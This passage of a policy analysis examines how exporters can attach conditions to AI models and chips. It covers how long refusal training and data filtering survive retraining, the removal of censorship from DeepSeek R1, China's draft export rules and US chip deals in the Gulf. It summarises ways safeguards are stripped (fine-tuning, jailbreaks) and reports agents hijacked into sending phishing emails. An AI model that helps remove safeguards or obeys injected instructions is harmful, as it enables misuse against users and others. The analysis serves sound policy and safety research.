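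A tax office that weakened its model's refusals in this way might not know it had done so, and it would probably not have broken Meta's licence, which forbids users to remove safeguards deliberately. In the terms used for loans, this would be a reversal that nobody decided on. The exporter could discover it only by testing the model again after the recipient had modified it.

### Do most recipients leave the refusals alone?

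Refusal training may still do a lot of good if few people try to remove it. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove it, and worry mainly about highly motivated attackers. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes gains nothing from a model that will also help with a weapon, and its doctors will use whichever version the IT department installs.

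There appears to be no published figure for the share of users who leave the safeguards in place. A single altered model can have many users, and one company's servers can download the same file thousands of times, so comparing the 3,471 altered models with the three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b doesn't show that removal is rare. Neither number includes copies that recipients retrained in private.

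The argument is also weaker for exports than for the general public. A government or a national AI company may choose one version of a model for thousands of users, so a few engineers can remove the refusals for all of them. Such a recipient can afford to hire those engineers. It may also have good reasons to remove the refusals, since a bomb disposal unit or a toxicology laboratory has little use for a model that declines every question about explosives or poisons.

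Refusals are therefore most likely to last where the recipient has no use for the forbidden answers, much as Chad left the oil region's share of revenue in place because it had no objection to it. They probably prevent some casual misuse by individual employees, but they offer an exporter little protection against the recipient itself.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. This is the most durable safeguard so far for models that anyone can download, and *Deep Ignorance* is the main study of it.

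O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter first searched documents for specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest, 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small language model checked the suspicious documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. Running the language model took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

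To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers tested the models on harmless biology knowledge that tends to accompany it. The standard test uses four-option multiple-choice questions and was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of this biology than the unfiltered one, with no apparent loss in their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers then tried to train the missing material into them with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text and up to 10,000 training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Those safeguards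 usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement on a very weak starting point. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing power. They add that this assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

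The main obstacle may be obtaining suitable text. The harmless test questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This should stop most amateurs, but it is less of a barrier to a government, which may already employ biologists who could collect the material.

Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question. In ordinary use, such a passage could come from a search tool or the recipient's own files. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made the models worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

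O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. This is reassuring for facts that are easy to look up and understand. But it doesn't cover a state laboratory with unpublished results, which already has the facts and would want the model for its general ability to reason about them. Filtering is designed to leave that ability intact.

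### Attempts to improve on filtering

The models that governments import are usually far larger than the ones in these experiments, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective with size. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tested removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data, and removing whole documents. Both methods worked better as the models grew. With words and phrases removed, their largest model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The word-level method slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

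Rathi and Radford's results on durability are more mixed. They compared filtering with "unlearning", in which a developer tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Unlearning is fragile, and the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, word-level filtering took 13 times as much retraining to undo as unlearning did, but removing whole documents took only 1.5 times as much. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents and found a much bigger advantage over safeguards added later. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different subjects, tests and safeguards, but an exporter should not assume that every filter will last as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

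Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering a subject out of the training data makes refusal training harder, since the model might then fail to recognise the questions it should decline. After the same refusal training, the model with word-level filtering declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusals, but only some kinds of filtering make this easy.

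In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, but also used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a loosely related idea, training on false biology, and found that it added little. Glarou and Jaggi had more success, which they measured by how much medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

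| Weights in the model | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

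At the largest size, suppression made the safeguard 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with each increase in model size. This growth is the most promising result because it suggests the method might work even better in a full-sized model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, or very roughly the length of twenty books. Medical text is also easy to find, so the experiment did not test how much a shortage of suitable text would slow an attacker.

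Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied models trained on protein sequences. Developers of biological models often leave virus data out of training as a safety measure. In this study, leaving it out made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected other tasks. Restoring the lost performance became more expensive as the models grew, but even for the largest, with three billion weights, it cost only $47 to $79 in computing time. A recipient would still need the excluded data.

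OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had this halving, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected. Halving the text is much milder than removing it, so this is not strong evidence against thorough filtering. But it does mean that a developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" is of little use to a buyer or regulator without details of what it removed and how well that worked.

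### What filtering cannot cover

Even perfect filtering would enforce only a few of the conditions that exporters care about. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can durably remove a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but does not work well for simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or obliging does not depend on particular facts.

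Most bans on misuse concern what the recipient does with a model's general abilities. A police force that wants to monitor journalists needs a model that can read messages, recognise names and write summaries, and so does a company that answers customers' letters. No developer could remove these abilities without ruining the product. Cybersecurity poses a similar difficulty, because finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to attack. Filtering is therefore best suited to weapons that depend on specialist knowledge, and a developer that wants to prevent surveillance with a downloadable model has to rely on refusals and licence terms.

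### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

Some developers now assume before release that someone will remove the model's refusals, and they test how dangerous it would be without them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, so what it does beforehand matters more. The test resembles a prior action on a loan, except that the exporter imposes it on itself.

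Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They were simulating an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The retrained model was generally weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory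 Group concluded that the retrained model also fell short of that level. These results contributed to the decision to release.

This is much better evidence than a count of how often the original model refuses, because it describes the model that a determined recipient could have. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it used a demanding method and published some unflattering scores. It also left the rival open models unmodified, so if anything it overstated how far gpt-oss went beyond what was already available.

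Other developers have adopted the approach. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, recommends requiring worst-case retraining tests before any open release.

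Both companies partly justified their decisions by comparing their models with ones people could already download. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each developer compares its model only with the most capable one already released, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

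A worst-case test can also go out of date. The weights stay the same, but training methods improve and new data appears, so someone in 2027 may get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025. The test covers only the dangers the developer chose to examine. OpenAI examined biology and cybersecurity, so an exporter cannot learn from its results whether a foreign police force could use the model for surveillance.

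Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages, beginning with monitored access to a hosted model and fine-tuning on the developer's own computers. At either stage, the developer can still see how people use the model and withdraw it if the tests missed something. But the recipient has to wait for local control, and the developer may never grant it.

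## Chinese models adapted abroad: which built-in restrictions remain

Chinese developers train their models to refuse or deflect certain political questions, but many people who download the models abroad don't want these restrictions and have no obligation to keep them. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change them. R1 therefore shows what happens to trained restrictions abroad when no contract or threat to cut off supply compels users to keep them.

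### What travels with the weights

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, promotes separatism or harms the country's image, among other things. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

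The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not bind a bank in Jakarta that runs a downloaded copy of a Chinese model. But if a developer uses the same weights for its Chinese service and its open release, it also exports the training it did to satisfy Chinese regulators.

Part of the censorship runs on the developer's servers, so it doesn't apply when someone abroad runs the model on their own computers. Early users of DeepSeek's own app saw it begin an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and then delete it, because a filter on DeepSeek's servers was checking the text as it appeared.

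Companies can avoid the filter by downloading R1, but the other restrictions are in the model's weights. Ollama's *r1-1776*, a download page for an altered version of R1, gives an example from the original model. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan instead of an answer. At least two American companies found that they had to retrain the model to remove such restrictions.

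### How strong the restrictions are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published some of the few measurements. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When asked politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

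The rates behind that ratio are low, even though the questions were chosen for their political sensitivity. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese.

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, in four languages. The score was the average share of party talking points that the model agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi scored only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek report, so the rise from 12% to 26% does not establish a trend.

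The centre is not neutral. It carried out the evaluation in response to a presidential plan for promoting American AI, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Different questions might have produced a smaller gap. But the centre also reported that Kimi was relatively uncensored in three of the four languages. An agency that wanted only to frighten foreign buyers would be unlikely to report that, so its figure for Chinese is more believable.

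The figures are also weak evidence about current models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers the model's abilities and cost but reports no censorship results. A government choosing V4 Pro today would have to run its own tests for political censorship.

DeepSeek's ordinary safety training was much weaker than that of its American rivals. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not report using the same technique on the political questions, so the two sets of figures can't be used to compare how well the party's views and the safety training held up against it.

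### Two companies retrain R1

Perplexity, an American company that sells an AI search engine, released R1 1776 in February 2025, an altered version of R1 named after the year of American independence. The company said it could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", as eWeek reported. Its reason was commercial as well as political, since a search engine fails its customers if it answers a question about Nvidia's shares with a statement on Taiwan.

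Perplexity tested its adapted model on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. According to *R1 1776*, the description published with the model, human reviewers and AI models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity concluded that the model was now "uncensored" and had kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning.

Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, which removed one set of refusals but also strengthened another. The company wanted to reduce "CCP-aligned restrictions and enhance harm protection", according to its documentation. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 training examples on topics where users had reported bias and 110,000 on safety and on requests a model should decline, so roughly a quarter of the examples were for harm protection.

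Microsoft reports that its version answers most of the questions that R1 had blocked, retains R1's general reasoning ability, and did better than Perplexity's R1 1776 on relevant safety benchmarks. The benchmark result doesn't show that Perplexity had damaged R1's safety training, because Microsoft had added safety examples and its model would probably have done better even if Perplexity had left R1's other refusals unchanged. And if the original R1 resisted malicious requests as poorly as R1-0528 did, Perplexity could not have weakened that resistance much.

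Both companies evaluated their own work, using tests built around topics they already knew about. Their results are good evidence that a recipient can remove most of the restrictions it targets, but weaker evidence that no others remain.

Microsoft's version is more instructive for exporters because the company changed the DeepSeek model's behaviour selectively. It removed the parts that served the Chinese government and added protections that suited its own customers. A foreign ministry with capable engineers could treat an American model the same way, keeping the refusals about nerve agents and removing those about surveillance.

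The retraining also has to be repeated for each new model, because retraining R1 did not change V3.1 or V4 Pro. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, a page on a site that connects customers with companies hosting AI models, showed in January 2026 that no provider there had served Microsoft's retrained version of R1 since 12 December 2025. By then, customers had newer models to choose from. A recipient that switches to DeepSeek's latest release takes on whatever restrictions DeepSeek has trained into it. An exporter cannot force an update on someone who holds the weights, but it can encourage them to switch by releasing a better model.

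### Restrictions that nobody looks for

Perplexity and Microsoft had the money and a strong reason to retrain a model with 671 billion weights. Most organisations that build on Chinese models have less money and less reason to retrain them.

The clearest evidence that restrictions can outlast an attempt to remove them comes from a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, that Perplexity also released. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched this version for subjects it would not discuss. They found little censorship in the unquantised model, but some answers from a quantised copy again followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. Quantising a model reduces the memory each weight takes up, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Users often do this to large models, and they would have no reason to repeat Perplexity's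 political tests afterwards.

That small model descends from Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek had trained further on answers written by R1. The researchers found signs of Chinese political training in DeepSeek's version. A buyer who checked only that the original weights came from an American company could have missed that training.

Several national projects have built on Chinese models. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a version of its SEA-LION model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. The first version of K2 Think, from G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi, also started from Qwen. There appears to be no published test of whether either model kept political restrictions. The developers may have tested privately, or their own training may have removed any restrictions, so these projects show only how the restrictions could spread.

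Ordinary adaptation does not necessarily remove the behavior a developer trained into a model. The fine-tuned Qwen models that Han and Takahashi tested were on average no less safe than the original. Their tests did not cover political restrictions, but these could well survive too.

Whether anyone notices a remaining restriction depends on who tests the model and in what language. Suppose a ministry in an Arabic-speaking country adapts Kimi K2 Thinking to answer questions about public services. Its staff test it in Arabic and English and find almost nothing wrong. A resident who later asks about Taiwan in Chinese could get a very different answer, and might be the only person who ever sees the restriction.

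Chad chose to keep the oil region's share of revenue, whereas the ministry in this example has never made a decision about Taiwan. If a newspaper published the model's answer, the ministry might have the model retrained within weeks or download a version that someone else had altered. A recipient will probably remove a restriction it resents as soon as it can, but one it has not noticed can last for years and then be removed because of a single complaint.

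Exporters could use precise refusals, which should last longer than broad ones, at least with recipients who are not seeking the forbidden help. Those recipients have a reason to investigate and retrain a model if its refusals keep interrupting legitimate work, but not if the refusals are so narrow that almost no honest user encounters them.

A company that never tests the model it has downloaded keeps the model's faults along with any useful refusals. CAISI also tested models working as agents, which carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

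### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has less control over published models than its domestic rules might suggest, and it largely accepts this in its latest proposal. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and excluded technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

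The thresholds for large models are high. According to an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on what China classes as "core" national data.

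How a restricted model reaches foreign users matters as much as its size. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the distinctions in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| A future open release | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
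| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| A small version running on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | An export that needs a licence |

The draft is therefore strictest when a single foreign customer wants to run an unpublished model on its own computers, and very lenient when the developer releases the same model to everyone. This seems to be a compromise between keeping dangerous abilities out of foreign hands and supporting open-source development, which the ministry also wants to do. It also reflects the fact that no licence could recall weights that people have already copied.

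The magazine applies the rules to specific models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion weights, but their open versions would face no real restriction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, falls below that threshold and would qualify for restriction by ranking in the top ten, but its weights are also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is large enough to be restricted and could not use the exemption because it has not been published.

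财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that open releases after the rules take effect would receive an automatic licence. A developer would presumably still have to file for it, which would give the ministry a chance to object before the weights went online. Officials have already considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

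If developers responded by publishing fewer models, more foreign users would have to rely on models that Chinese companies host and filter. Perplexity could not have produced R1 1776 from such a service, because it would not have had the weights.

Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers of the listed technologies, including sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner. They must state the recipient and the intended use. The announcement mentions no later checks on that use and does not require recipients to keep a model's refusals, political or otherwise.

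China has more power over AI companies than over copies of models that people have already downloaded. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said that it had ended the arrangement and would operate independently. In that case the regulators had an identifiable buyer and seller to deal with, whereas someone who downloaded R1 in 2025 can keep using it without Beijing's approval.

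## Chips and data centres in the Gulf: conditions tied to supply

Buyers of advanced chips depend on their supplier more than people who download a model do, because they usually want more chips, and newer ones. The United States has used this dependence to set conditions for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Its main concern is that Chinese companies might obtain the chips or rent time on them.

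### Who runs the data centres

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four deals that leave American companies with very different amounts of control. The table shows the status of each deal in October 2025.

| Deal | Who owns the site | Who runs the AI systems | Known security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | A binding agreement between the two companies |
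| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US companies, as planned | Only a general partnership between the two governments |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud service; Humain builds and runs the models | None published |
| NVIDIA and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None published |

Stargate UAE is a planned ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Humain and Amazon plan to invest more than $5 billion in a joint project. Humain's deal with NVIDIA starts with 18,000 GB300 chips, which the Saudis want to use to train national AI models.

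The NVIDIA deal gives the recipient the most local control. NVIDIA supplies the hardware and software, and Humain decides who uses them. Chavez points out that an export licence can limit how a buyer uses chips but gives the US government little information about what happens inside the data centre. If a Humain customer broke the rules, American officials would have to find out and then persuade Humain to act.

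### Microsoft and G42

G42's close work with Chinese companies, including Huawei, worried American officials. G42 cut those business ties in November 2023. In April 2024, Microsoft invested in G42, took a seat on its board and signed the assurance agreement with it.

Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement. Chavez pieces together its main terms from public reports. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance. G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. A breach can lead to financial penalties, and either side can take a dispute to arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

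These terms are stronger than those in a model licence, but they appear to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings. G42's projects with other suppliers fall outside them. Microsoft also owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it has a commercial reason not to start a case in London.

G42 made some of its biggest concessions outside the agreement. It removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and began screening its business partners against a US government list. Chavez describes these as voluntary decisions that G42 made partly in anticipation of the agreement. They resemble the prior actions the IMF demands before approving a loan, and they show that the prospect of supply can produce large changes quickly. But G42 could apparently reverse them without breaching its contract with Microsoft.

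In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a data centre that Microsoft would run in the UAE. G42 had more trouble getting large numbers of chips for itself. In October 2025 the Trump administration approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). By then the UAE had promised matching investments in the United States.

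G42 told Semafor that its security already met or exceeded the licence conditions. It used only Western hardware, kept its computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cooling and cameras, and barred Chinese nationals from working in its data centres. Its monitoring could also flag usage patterns that suggested a customer was training a very large model.

A month later, G42 and Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not list them or explain what had changed since October.

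In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to show American officials who was using its chips, through a system that would verify the hardware's location and physical control and give continuous information about authorised use. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". It was still only a plan in April, when the State Department said in a statement that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). The department did describe another part of G42's security arrangements, its Regulated Technology Environment, as already operational.

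The United States relaxed its controls anyway. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. To keep this access after that date, they must become US companies or apply again. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have the same access with no expiry date, as do eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Most other Emirati companies still need a licence.

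Two years after the assurance agreement, G42 could buy the most advanced American chips for its own systems, which the agreement does not appear to cover.

### Who checks each condition

The Commerce Department has not published the security terms it set for G42 and Humain. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, require usage logs and audits, and give American officials the right to carry out inspections. The table combines these expected terms with those the companies and the US government have described.

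| Condition | Who checks it | How a breach could come to light | What the exporter could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese customers | The data centre's operator; also the joint committee for Microsoft's systems | Checks on identity and ownership; usage records | The customer's account; more chips |
| Secure buildings and networks | The operator; American inspectors, if the licence allows them in | Inspections and alarms | More chips |
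| No Chinese equipment or staff | The operator; American inspectors, as above | Equipment inventories and staff records | More chips |
| Regular reports | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Late, missing or inconsistent reports | More chips |
| Chips stay at the approved site | The operator; the Bureau's export control staff in the UAE | Counting the chips; the location checks that G42 has proposed | More chips |

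The operator does most of the checking, so it is much easier to trust that the conditions are being met when the operator is an American company that could lose its reputation and licences. When G42 or Humain runs the system, the US government has to rely largely on that company's own reports and on occasional visits.

The last column also shows how few penalties the US government has. Refusing to sell more chips is a severe response to a late report or a badly screened customer, and it would also cost NVIDIA money. Officials may therefore overlook small breaches. Microsoft has milder options for the systems it runs, such as closing one account or seeking a payment from G42.

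Hardly any of the known conditions limit what the Emirati or Saudi state does with AI, so even full compliance with the chip conditions would not prevent domestic surveillance. Microsoft says its agreement with G42 covers "responsible AI", but the public terms mainly concern China. This matters because Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reporting that US intelligence agencies had identified a social media app, formerly run by G42's chief executive, as an Emirati spying tool.

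### From batches to an expiry date

Until July 2026, the Commerce Department licensed chips in batches, so a buyer's compliance with the conditions on one batch could affect approval of the next. Under a preliminary 2025 agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. The 35,000 approved in November were about a third of G42's yearly share, so the company had good reason to satisfy the department before asking for the rest.

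The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the deals but calls the security requirements a "vague mandate" and asks the department to publish them. The IMF publishes far more about its programmes, including which targets Ghana missed before its latest review. Nobody outside the governments and companies can find out which requirements G42 has missed, if any.

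An exporter that stops supplying chips keeps the undelivered ones, but those already in Abu Dhabi go on working, much as Chad's pipeline kept carrying oil after the World Bank suspended its aid. The July rule makes this more important because it replaces a fixed batch with a period of licence-free buying and sets no limit on the number of chips. G42 therefore has an incentive to take delivery of as many as it can before April 2027, and each delivery slightly weakens the threat of losing access.

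Chips, however, lose value faster than pipelines. The Middle East Institute notes that chips have only a short period of peak performance before a new generation appears. A data centre cut off from new chips in 2027 could still run the models it already had, but it would fall behind competitors with newer hardware. So the exporter's leverage shrinks after each delivery and partly recovers when the next generation arrives.

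Gradual growth creates another problem, which Chavez calls "drift". He imagines an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change complies with the rules, but the site eventually becomes much larger than the one American officials assessed. Issuing licences in batches gives officials regular chances to reassess the whole site, but G42's exemption removes those chances until the exemption expires.

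### What is known about compliance

No one appears to have published an audit of any of the four deals, or to have publicly confirmed a case of chips leaving one of these data centres for China. The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because the people best placed to discover one work for the operators.

American officials have praised the UAE. The July rule calls it a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and Helberg testified that the Emirati government had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he also said G42 had, to the best of his knowledge, severed its Chinese ties.

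The Senate Democrats' report is much more critical. It cites an October 2025 Financial Times article reporting that American spies had caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. The intelligence dates from the Biden administration, so it may describe conduct before G42 made its commitments. The report also says that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm, named in the footnotes as Lunate and also based in Abu Dhabi, instead of cutting the connection completely. If that account is right, G42 met the demand to divest largely on paper, because the holdings stayed in Emirati hands. The report is a partisan document that accuses the Trump family of corruption, but on these points it relies on newspaper investigations.

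Republicans have worried about G42 too. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any further agreements. After the July rule, the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove published a letter raising "significant concerns" about whether G42 had enough safeguards against diversion to China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagreed and wanted to correct "inaccurate" commentary on the rule change, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

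The Bureau may not have enough staff to enforce the conditions. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) noted that the Bureau had given G42 licence-free access while its chief was calling enforcement understaffed. At a House hearing that week, he asked for a 147% increase in the enforcement unit's budget, partly to station more people overseas, according to Govly (2026).

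The best-known recent allegations of diversion concern Megaspeed, a company outside the Gulf deals that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for NVIDIA chips. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that some of the chips may have gone to China. The case is not evidence about G42, but it suggests that American officials can lose track of very large purchases.

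A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. Its engineers can train a model in a foreign data centre over the internet, and an inspector who counts the chips there will find none missing. Export controls had focused on where chips went and who owned them, so it was much less clear what they required of a data centre that rented computing power to a Chinese customer.

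### The rule of November 2026

The US rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai.

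According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule treats computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance" as significant. That is roughly 750 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, a tiny part of what G42 may buy. The rule counts data centres that work as one system together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer between two connected buildings. A customer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media.

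The most important provision for chips already abroad requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company. Those already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security is thus using data centres' demand for more chips to control how they use the ones they already have.

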